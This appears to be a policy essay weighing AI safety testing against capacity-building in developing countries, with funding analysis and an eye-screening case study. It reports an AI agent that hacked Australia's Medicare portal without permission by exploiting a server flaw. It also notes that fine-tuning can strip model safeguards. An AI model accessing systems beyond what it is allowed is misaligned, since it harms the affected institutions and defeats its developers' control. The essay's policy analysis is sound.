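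Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the intrusion in a speech at the UN later that month and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. Three other Australian government systems may also have been compromised. AI agents had hacked American government sites too, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

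The direct damage was minor, as Albanese said, but the case shows how one firm's model can cause harm on another continent, and how much the victim depends on that firm for information. The prime minister's department reached a similar view in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, said that developers have the clearest view of how their models behave, and expected more incidents.

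But a safety test just before release would have come too late in this case, because OpenAI had not yet released the agent. It might have helped if OpenAI or an outside body had first tested, on a network closed off from the internet, whether the agent stopped when it was denied access. Ordinary security might also have helped, because the agent exploited a flaw in the government's own server. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a series of gaps in Australia's cyber defences.

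Australia could respond once OpenAI told it about the intrusion, because it had staff who checked the inbox daily, a security centre that worked around the clock, and specialists who could reproduce the attack. A state without such people could still have taken the portal offline, if somebody read the email and knew who ran the server. It could also have accepted the briefing and evidence that OpenAI offered, or asked a friendly government or a private contractor to check the flaw. But it could not have judged for itself whether patients' records were safe, or searched its other systems for signs of the same agent. Even Australia, with its experts, could do nothing about the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote, and a state without them would have been in the same position.

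### Why the Global South has its own reasons to worry

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer states have more to lose from advanced AI than Australia does. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable work and can pursue long-term goals with little human help. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They accept that governments in the Global South have urgent problems that take up most of their attention and money, but argue that this technology would make several of those problems worse.

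The paper describes six risks but does not discuss which of them a safety test could detect, so the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Risk | Why the Global South is more exposed | Could testing the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost export income | Many economies depend on cheap labour, and foreign companies could automate the work they now send there | No, because the model would be working as intended |
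| Deadlier armed conflict | Africa, Asia and the Middle East have the most conflicts, and foreign powers already supply drones to some of them | Partly, by measuring skill at cyberattack or weapon design |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Many countries have a recent history of repression, with weak courts and underfunded civil society | Hardly, because surveillance depends on who uses the model |
| Manipulation | Surveys find more trust in AI, and people have had less schooling on average | Partly, by measuring how well the model persuades or deceives |
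| Cultural subordination | Developers train models largely on Western data and judgements | Partly, by comparing the model's answers with local values |
| Mass death from AI that pursues the wrong goals | Everyone is exposed, but rich countries receive most of the benefits | Partly, unless the model hides its goals |

Abungu and colleagues also explain why these countries could not rely on protections at home. If a government blocked a dangerous model, people could still reach it through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. The data centres running the model might also be in another country. When the paper appeared, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. They conclude that these countries should try to influence the models during development. Governments could appoint expert groups specifically to study highly capable AI,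 and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states.

The economic argument is the most concrete, since companies already send call-centre and computing work abroad and could bring it back. The discussion of manipulation is weaker because it relies on general surveys of trust and research on misinformation, not direct tests of whether people in poorer countries would be easier to manipulate. Much of the rest is based on extrapolating from other experts' forecasts, without giving probabilities. As the table suggests, the paper makes a better case for paying attention to frontier AI than for testing it before doing anything else, because safety tests would not protect call-centre workers from being replaced by a model that does their job well.

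### Whether "safety" means the fears of rich countries

Critics object that the safety agenda reflects the worries of people in rich countries, such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control, while people elsewhere face harms that are already happening. The Global South Alliance seemed to have a similar objection in mind when it complained about the narrow focus of past summits. Some evidence supports the critics. The United Nations Panel cites an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries into sexualised deepfakes, and testing the newest model's knowledge of viruses does not protect those children.

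One argument for testing first is that the dangers testers look for would hit poorer countries at least as hard as richer ones. The Panel finds the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it relies on foreign software and has less capacity to limit the damage. When a model finds a flaw in Linux, a large bank can patch it within days, while a district hospital without a technician may stay exposed for months. Western scientists are not the only ones warning of the dangers. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair from the Philippines, said in UN News' *'The science is here'* that the risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high".

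This answers the claim that only rich countries are in danger, but it does not show that testers are measuring the right things. They could add tools that produce deepfakes of children to their list and still test for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, though each addition costs money. The companies and countries with the most computing power have the most say over what gets tested, because of the "concentration of evidence" that the Costa Rican co-chair described.

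### Tests without the power to stop a release

A safety test doesn't protect anyone if the developer can ignore the result. According to the United Nations Panel, companies set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and nobody outside the companies verifies them. Public confidence in a model's safety therefore depends largely on its developer's goodwill.

Even so, test results can protect people when no regulator has a veto. After developers found that their newest models were good at finding software flaws, they limited access to selected organisations, which used the models for defence. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and users everywhere could install the repaired version. But the developers limited access voluntarily, and a company falling behind a rival might not.

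Some governments are acquiring the power to require safety testing. In November 2026 Australia announced a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Officials also recommended considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Such an offence could apply to an unreleased agent like the one in the Medicare case, which would fall outside a power that covered only releases.

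These powers would be very unequal. The American government could hold up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company is American. Australia can threaten fines because developers want to keep selling there. A small, poor country that demanded an independent check might go without the model, so it would depend on other countries' vetoes for protection against frontier risks.

A government also needs people who can use its legal powers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government's plan provided for people to test the models and how anyone would know they were capable.

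## The case that each depends on the other

Some writers refuse to rank capacity-building and safety testing because they think each aim fails without the other. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that developing countries need safety skills to adopt AI successfully. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that safety testing overlooks many of the harms AI does in Africa, and will continue to do so until African institutions can produce their own evidence. If both arguments are right, a donor who pays for only one of the two aims wastes part of the money.

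### Safety skills as a condition for adoption

Wiaterek and two colleagues were responding to a change of emphasis at the AI summits. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the dangers of frontier models, whereas the Paris summit celebrated large investments and treated regulation as a possible obstacle. The declaration from a 2025 summit on AI in Africa, held in Kigali, focused more on development than on risk. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries in the "Global Majority", roughly those that UN documents call the Global South, will not get lasting benefits from AI without safety and security.

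Part of their case is the cost of failure. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the economy about 2.4% of a year's output, and AI that helps attackers could make such attacks more frequent. The rest is about trust. People take up a new technology when they believe it will work without harming them, and investors prefer countries with clear and stable rules. The authors think, for example, that M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, spread so widely because its security and institutional backing reassured users.

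Wiaterek and Perlo's conference paper *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (2025) calls the supposed trade-off between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy". It lists laws, agencies, trained staff and a culture of safety as the components of safety capacity. Wiaterek and Perlo would prefer that poorer countries research questions existing institutes neglect rather than copy those institutes' work. Examples include how safely models behave in local languages and how AI affects people who work in the informal economy.

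Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, which complicates the argument from trust. If so, people there will adopt AI whether or not anyone has tested it, and the danger is that they will adopt systems that don't deserve their trust. That is still a good reason to test, but the tests would then discourage adoption at least as often as they encouraged it. The examples also come from outside AI. M-PESA shows that a secure service can spread quickly, not that an equally useful but less secure one would have failed. Costa Rica's agencies might have gained more from ordinary computer security than from any test of an AI model.

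### Harms outside the frontier tests

Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, which studies digital policy, and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. She takes issue with a remark that Guterres made in opening the Geneva Dialogue, that safety travels with the technology when countries align how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. In her view this assumes that countries already agree on what safety is. The AI safety institutes mostly look for model risks, such as help with biological weapons or attempts to deceive the tester. Many of the harms that Africans experience are deployment risks. Orembo gives four examples:

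- a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers
- a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse
- an automated welfare system with no means of appeal
- a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested.

She calls risk "relational", meaning that it depends on the institutions and people around a model as well as its code. A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still do harm after a company exports it.

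Her article is most useful in explaining how this happens. Many safety measures rely on disclosure, which works only if somebody responds to it. Suppose a lender publishes a report admitting that its software rejects most applicants without payslips. In a country with an active press, a data protection authority and working courts, a journalist may write about the report, the authority may investigate, and the lender may have to change the software. In a country where few workers have payslips and the authority has hardly any staff, the lender can publish the same report and keep using the software unchanged.

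The United Nations Panel similarly says that testers must evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not the model alone. But testing would address only some of Orembo's examples. Testers could measure how often the credit software rejects informal workers or how often the translation model makes a dangerous mistake. A compulsory identity programme or a welfare decision without appeal could harm people even if the AI never made an error, and the remedy for those is law. Her argument therefore supports investing in courts and regulators as much as in evaluation capacity. She does not estimate how much harm comes from each source, though she would say this is the problem, since few people are measuring deployment risks at all.

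Orembo considers the dangers the frontier tests are meant to detect legitimate concerns, and she does not want the tests to stop. She also wants African institutions that can test imported systems, preferably by pooling experts in a regional body. Kenya has joined the international network of AI safety institutes and set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. According to Orembo, Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

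### What each aim contributes to the other

Capacity-building improves safety first of all because local people notice faults that developers miss. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The United Nations Panel reports that machine translation into or out of the language has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. A nurse who spoke both languages would catch such a mistake in seconds, but a developer who did not know Tigrinya would miss it because the sentence would still be fluent.

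Spotting a fault protects other users only if someone reports it. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, but neither can include a harm that nobody has recorded. A patient who takes the wrong medicine may never learn that software translated the label. Orembo points out that civil-society groups often come across such harms long before they appear in any formal system. Training and paying those groups to document cases would be a modest form of capacity-building that would directly improve safety, including for users of the same software abroad. Someone then has to act on the reports, and the staffing problems in Penda's clinics and the Medicare case bear on whether that happens.

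Testing in turn helps build capacity, because buyers can use the results to decide what to adopt. The United Nations Panel describes an AI assistant in one country's national health app that correctly judged what kind of care a patient needed in 93% of cases, while a comparable foreign product was right in 85%. Without those results, a ministry might well have chosen the foreign product for its reputation. Tests also show what needs adapting, provided the testers record why a system failed as well as how often.

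Advocates add that testing trains the people who take part. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other links. All of these links appear in the history of one system, which researchers have followed from the laboratory into clinics in two countries.

### An eye-screening system in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment can usually save their sight if the damage is found early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google developed software to look for the damage in photographs of the back of the eye.

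Researchers judge such software by its sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it flags) and its specificity (the share of eyes without the disease that it clears). *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with those of earlier studies. The first row below uses the more sensitive of two settings the developers tried. The studies looked for slightly different grades of disease, so small differences between rows mean little.

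| Photographs (year of publication) | What the software looked for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, from existing files (2016) | Disease that calls for a referral | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Thai, from existing files (2019) | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Thai, from patients in clinics (2022) | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Indian, from patients in clinics (2025) | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

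The software had problems in Thai clinics, even though it read stored Thai photographs about as accurately as American ones and had the European approval that Thailand accepts. The causes of these problems could not be detected from an accuracy score.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinics worked before they had the software. A nurse photographed each patient's eyes and emailed the pictures in batches to a specialist, who usually replied within one to two weeks but sometimes took up to ten weeks. The software was meant to give an answer in under ten minutes. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics to watch nurses use it and interview them.

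The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to avoid unreliable readings. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. When the software rejected a picture, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's wages. Some nurses were sure that the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and wasted time retaking them. The slow internet connection added to the delay. Each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

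A review of AI in poor settings, *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), concludes that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights. They could certainly have told the developers about the lighting and the internet. But discovering that the software would reject a fifth of the pictures probably required a trial.

The researchers responded by changing the referral rule, not the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that clinics stopped automatically referring every patient whose picture was rejected, and eye specialists instead reviewed those pictures alongside the patients' medical records. This spared some patients a needless journey. Google's team then held workshops in which nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites designed their own procedures and looked for obstacles in advance.

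Those workshops are the best evidence in this case that testing trains staff, because testers need to look for obstacles in advance. The nurses hoped to learn from the software's readings and to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their judgement. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. But these were only hopes, and they were more about using the software than testing it.

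A larger study of the software's accuracy ran alongside the visits. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The software found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while retinal specialists checking the same pictures found 84.8%. Specificity was nearly equal. The software could therefore find more disease than specialists and still send people on pointless journeys. In a comment on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven". They argued that success would depend less on accuracy than on whether the local health system could treat the patients the software found.

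India had such a system in the Aravind Eye Hospitals, which began working with Google in 2018. By 2025 the software had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. To check it, Brant and colleagues drew random samples of photographs roughly every three months and had three ophthalmologists grade each photograph. Among 4,537 photographs on which the graders agreed, the software detected 97.0% of the severe cases it could read. It graded the rest of those cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease was referred.

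The software still rejected 20.9% of these photographs, while the human graders found only 13.1% unreadable. In these pictures, which came from patients screened between January 2019 and July 2023, it was refusing about as large a share as it had in Thailand. The difference was in what happened next. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If none was readable, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again, and they referred patients whose pictures the software still could not read. At many of the sites an ophthalmologist also examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely. (The sample contained one photograph per patient, so it does not show how many people ended up without a result.)

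These gains can be traced, at least roughly, to three sources. The software's ability to recognise disease came from its original development, which used photographs from three Indian hospitals as well as American ones. Testing in the clinics led to the change in Thailand's referral rule and provided evidence that the software remained accurate in India. Existing care supplied the eye drops, second opinions and treatment.

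Quick results also have some value of their own. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients went to a follow-up appointment within a month if AI had helped read their photographs, compared with 39.6% of the others. The trial had only 275 patients and a high dropout rate. Even if the difference is real, about half of the AI group did not get the follow-up, and more accurate software would not have changed that.

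The United Nations Panel says the Indian programme, in combination with the care network that was already there, has saved thousands of people from preventable blindness. This may be true, but the published data do not follow patients beyond referral. Brant and colleagues estimate that at least 22,200 patients with severe disease have been referred since 2019. They do not report how many had treatment or kept their sight, or how many Aravind's doctors would have found anyway.

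The case is strong evidence for testing a system where people will use it, but weaker evidence that a country must have its own testers, since visitors found the faults by watching carefully and listening to the nurses. Google's researchers led the fieldwork in Thailand, in partnership with the health ministry, and the graders who checked the Indian photographs were American ophthalmologists.

### When capacity spreads misuse

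Building capacity can also make AI more dangerous, especially when it relies on open-weight models. These models are attractive because local engineers can adapt them. Hassidim and Chou report in *Google Research at The Check Up* (2026) that the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi has used MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, in applications that sort outpatients and screen for skin disease. Singapore's health ministry is adapting the same model for its clinics. Elsewhere in the Global South, developers have used open-weight models to predict crop yields and read medical images.

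Engineers adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples until its behaviour changes. A health ministry might fine-tune a model on several thousand good answers to questions about malaria, while a fraudster might use the same procedure with examples in which the model obeys requests it was trained to refuse. Anyone who releases a model that ministries can adapt therefore also allows fraudsters to adapt it. The United Nations Panel reports that people can fine-tune even small open models to be as persuasive as the leading ones, and that offenders can train open models on images of child sexual abuse.

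The ministry may also weaken the safeguards unintentionally. The Panel warns that fine-tuning can degrade them as well as remove them. Since a retrained model is in effect a new one, anyone who pays for this kind of adaptation should also pay to test the model again.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for all users at once, but each copy of an open-weight model keeps a fault until its user replaces it. A hospital that chooses an open-weight model because no foreign supplier can take it away also becomes responsible for learning about faults and fixing them.

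Despite these dangers, open-weight models increase resilience, mainly by protecting users from losing access if a provider withdraws a model and by giving them control over sensitive data. Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model more closely than a closed one. The United Nations Panel judges that developers of closed models have the greatest ability to limit misuse, but that even this is insufficient.

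The risk of adapting an open-weight model depends on what the model can do. A ministry that adapts a medical model anyone can already download gives criminals little they did not already have, and it may gain a service that nobody can withdraw. For such models, the gains in resilience probably outweigh the added risk. The balance is different for an open-weight model that could find flaws in hospital computers as well as the restricted models of spring 2026 did, because attackers everywhere could use it within days and the developer could not recall it. In that case, the developer's decision to release the model matters more than the ministry's decision to adapt it. Testers would need to examine the model before release with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them afterwards. Few countries that hope to build on open-weight models can run such a test, so they depend on frontier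 testing elsewhere to keep this route to capacity reasonably safe.

### The choices that remain

Critics who accept all these links can still object that calling the aims complementary hides the choices between them. Economists call two goods complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with cameras and people trained to use them. A clinic that needs both must still decide how much to spend on each. Wiaterek and Perlo recognise that governments in the Global South have scarce resources and competing needs. Such a government could agree that safety helps development and still not know what to give up to pay for it.

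Broad definitions of safety obscure how much the links between capacity-building and safety testing vary in strength. Wiaterek and colleagues include protection against everything from catastrophic misuse to labour-market disruption, and under a definition that wide, almost any well-run public programme serves both aims. Under narrower definitions, local testing and local adaptation still depend closely on each other, as the Thai clinics found, but frontier testing and general capacity are much less connected. A new data centre in Nairobi does little to help specialists in London find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Nor will the specialists' findings help a nurse in Chiang Mai take clearer photographs.

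The claim that both are necessary doesn't settle whether the next sum of money should go to testers or to nurses, which is the decision most governments face. Defenders can reply that it at least rules out the extremes. A ministry should not buy software for every clinic and never check it, or pay for elaborate testing when no clinic can run the software. That is sound advice, but few governments are considering either course.

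The eye-screening programmes faced decisions of this kind. In India, the developers set the software to miss as few severe cases as possible, so only about half of the patients it flagged as severe had severe disease, although some of the others had milder disease that also needed attention. A hospital network with many eye doctors can see the extra patients, but in a district with one specialist they would lengthen the wait for people who are going blind. Brant and colleagues leave finding the best setting for each institution to future work. They also recommend that companies publish regular checks like theirs, though they admit the process is costly.

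In Thailand, the new rule for rejected photographs saved patients a journey by using more of the specialists' time. The country has 200 retinal specialists, and they cannot treat patients while they are reviewing blurred pictures.

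## Whether the two compete for the same money, staff and political attention

Money, trained testers and diplomats' attention are all limited, but capacity-building and safety testing compete for them only when somebody could use the same dollar or hour for either. If a science ministry funds frontier testing and an aid agency funds training abroad, cancelling a test does not create more training places unless a finance minister moves the money to the aid agency.

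### The sums on offer

Most of the large sums in this debate are requests or plans. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres set a target for a Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) lead the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which UNDP (2026) presents as a way to raise productivity in Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, reports a separate plan from Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank. On the safety side, in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offers grants for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, for instance as independent evaluators.

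| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | Requested in February 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Launched in February 2026, still inviting funders in October |
| Adesina's Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion | Proposed by November 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation grants | About $10 million | Open to applicants until October 2026 |

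None of these figures records money spent, and the table lacks the latest budgets of the British, American, Indian and Singaporean AI safety institutes. It therefore cannot show whether governments spend more on testing or on capacity-building.

The AI 10 Billion Initiative may also add less new money than its name suggests. UNDP describes its role as "orchestrating" the money, and says that governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital but lack a shared focus. Some of the $1 billion a year could therefore be loans and investments that would have been made anyway. The initiative will begin in five countries and extend to twenty by the end of 2027. Its planned uses include decision support for clinics and credit tools for market traders. Both can do harm if nobody tests them locally, but UNDP's announcement does not mention safety testing.

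China has offered 5,000 training places rather than a sum of money. At an assumed $20,000 each, they would cost $100 million, a thirtieth of the Global Fund's target. All these amounts are small compared with commercial spending. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. If the Global Fund met its target, it would equal about 0.6% of that investment.

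### What the Global Fund would pay for

Guterres first set out the Fund in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report the General Assembly had requested through the Global Digital Compact. He sorts countries into five tiers, from the "AI nascent", which have unreliable electricity, little data and few experts, to the "AI developers", which build the most advanced models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of nascent countries move up one tier in two to four years.

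Each country would acquire a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning basic skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy and a part in international cooperation. Local engineers would reuse existing models, and the computing power could come from a small local facility supplemented by rented cloud services. A national AI centre would manage the shared equipment, assess each sector's needs, lead training and take part in talks on international standards. Many countries would start from very little, since 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

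Safety has a small place in this plan. The minimum capacity includes the conditions for "impactful and safe experimentation", and Guterres expects regulators to learn enough to write guidelines on risk. He cites a German programme that teaches officials to assess an algorithm's likely effects and to set rules for buying AI. But no component funds the testing of AI systems, and evaluation in the United Nations financing report means checking whether the funded projects worked. A country could still request money for testers as part of its skills funding, because the grants would depend on each country's stated needs.

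The UN has since given testing more weight. In November 2026 its Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel's brief lists the ability to evaluate AI systems among the factors that determine whether a country benefits from them. On 23 November Guterres asked for stronger national capacity to test whether systems work safely in local settings, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither text shows how much of the Fund, if any, would go to testing.

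Governments and foundations would provide the Fund's core money through voluntary contributions. Because many of them are short of cash, Guterres also proposes less conventional methods of raising money. The last column below is an inference from how each method works.

| Option | How it would work | What the money might otherwise have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from technology platforms | Companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions | The companies' own spending or profits |
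| AI development bonds | Donors promise payments over many years, and investors who buy the bonds supply the cash at once | Aid in later years |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel a country's debt if it spends an equivalent amount on AI | Repayments to creditors, or the debtor's other public services |
| Co-financing | Development banks lend alongside the Fund's grants | Other development loans |

None of these would draw directly on a safety institute's budget, but they might not raise much. To collect $1 billion a year, the platforms would have to apply the contribution to $2 trillion of transactions at the highest rate, or $10 trillion at the lowest. The precedent Guterres cites, a charge on airline tickets for the health agency Unitaid, has raised a little over $2.5 billion since 2006. At that pace, a $3 billion fund would take more than 20 years to fill.

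### What has happened to the Fund

Sixteen months after the financing report, EconoTimes still described the Fund as something Guterres had proposed. The United Nations page *Objective 5.9*, which tracks this part of the Global Digital Compact, lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly reviewed two decades of digital development policy. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), the Group of 77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, while the EU and others preferred to keep to existing processes. The EU's position largely prevailed. On finance, the Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* invites the ITU to form an internal task force "within existing resources" and report in 2027.

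In Geneva the following July, Guterres said he would "shortly" submit recommendations for the Fund to the Assembly. He had still not submitted them later that month, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He is now stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his successor will probably have to find the donors.

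A cheaper part of the plan, a network of centres that share expertise and facilities, has advanced faster. Guterres invited governments to nominate centres, and by November the network had 27 in five regions. Governments seem more willing to lend people and equipment than to pay into a common fund.

### Aid, science and security budgets

The Fund's slow progress is poor evidence that safety testing has taken its money. The Assembly asked for voluntary finance, particularly from companies and foundations, and the financing report adds governments and development banks as possible sources. Most of these would give or lend to support development. Governments have a different motive for frontier testing, which is to protect their own citizens from dangerous models. They can therefore pay for it from science or security budgets that were unlikely to fund a computing centre in Malawi.

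The funding is not entirely separate, however. A foundation interested in AI can fund either aim, and a finance minister looking for savings can cut both, or cut one to protect the other. In a small country, one digital ministry may pay for both. The financing report describes growing fiscal pressure throughout the international system, which makes such choices more likely. It gives no example, though, of a donor that cut capacity-building to pay for safety testing.

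Capacity-building funds compete more obviously with one another. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and Guterres warns that several such announcements had no clear source of money. He lists "competition between funds" among the risks, along with duplicated administration and projects that do not match countries' needs. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, the recent announcements might leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. The AI 10 Billion Initiative and Adesina's proposal have since added to the African schemes that need backers.

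The two aims compete most directly within a single country's grant. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. If the Fund divided $1 billion to $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. If one country hired ten testers at a cost of $50,000 each per year, they would cost $2 million over four years, or between 6% and 18% of its grant. The country would have to give up some training or computing power to pay them, but it could afford both aims. If fewer countries shared the money, each grant would be larger and the testers would take up a smaller share of it.

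Some spending serves both capacity-building and safety testing. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN Panel's brief found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity but currently attract the least money. A health ministry that pays people to record and transcribe questions in a local language can use most of the recordings to adapt a chatbot and the rest to test it. It has to keep the two sets apart so that the model cannot memorise the test, but it would pay only once to find speakers, obtain their consent and check the transcripts.

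Frontier testing offers far fewer savings of this kind. But frontier testing and general capacity, the two aims with the least in common, also draw on the most widely separated budgets, so they rarely compete directly for funds.

### The American position

The American government opposes UN governance of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributes this opposition to a view that international rules would slow innovation and the spread of American values. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council. He also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

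The US position has held since then. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the UN's Scientific Panel, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, but added that he wanted to keep America's lead safely and responsibly.

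The US government wants other countries to adopt American AI. An executive order of July 2025 promotes exports of American technology, standards and governance models. Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. A developing country might gain computing power and training from such an arrangement, but it would become more dependent on a supplier that can withdraw its services.

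These policies make a large American contribution to a UN fund unlikely. They also weaken the proposal for donations from technology platforms, because many of the biggest are American and the donations would be voluntary. Even so, Microsoft and Meta both spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue, which American officials did not attend, and Microsoft's president called for private investment to narrow the gaps in capacity. CSIS notes that companies improve their reputation and gain business by taking part. But they could get much of the same benefit by building data centres for paying customers, without giving the UN any control over the money.

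More of the cost would then fall on other governments and on foundations. European governments are obvious candidates, but in December 2025 they did not support the stronger commitments that the Group of 77 wanted. Money the United States withholds from the Fund does not automatically go to safety testing, and American reluctance does little for testing at the UN, since the administration also objects to common international rules on risk.

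### People who can test

Skilled people are harder to share than money. Capacity-building and safety testing need many of the same software engineers, statisticians and officials who understand AI, and a country at the bottom of the UN's scale has very few of them. Under the financing report's plan, its national AI centre would already have to manage equipment, study each sector's needs, run courses and attend talks on standards. If the centre also had to test a hospital's chatbot, its staff would have to postpone one of those jobs.

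The two priorities compete less for specialists. A virologist and a Hausa-speaking midwife cannot do each other's tests, so hiring one does not make the other harder to hire. The two priorities compete mostly for people who design tests, write the software that runs them and interpret the results, because these people can work on either kind of risk.

Training eases the shortage if the trainees stay. The financing report recommends incentives for graduates to remain in their country and ways for experts who have moved abroad to help from there. It also predicts that new universities, companies and research groups will create skilled jobs, which would limit the brain drain. But it gives no figures on how many trained people leave or where they go, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

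If a ministry pays to train eight evaluators and a richer foreign laboratory hires three of them, frontier testing may gain, but the ministry has subsidised the laboratory and lost more than a third of its new staff. Astralis, which calls for middle powers to contribute to AI safety, describes them as "sources of talent". A country can supply talent through experts who work at a local institute or through experts who emigrate. Higher pay at home or remote-work contracts would make experts more likely to stay, though remote workers' hours would still go to the foreign employer.

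The UN has its own staffing problem. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies was responsible for the financing report and also supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*, the office has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding. The time its officials spend looking for donors to the Fund leaves them less time to help the Panel with evidence on risk.

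### Time on diplomatic agendas

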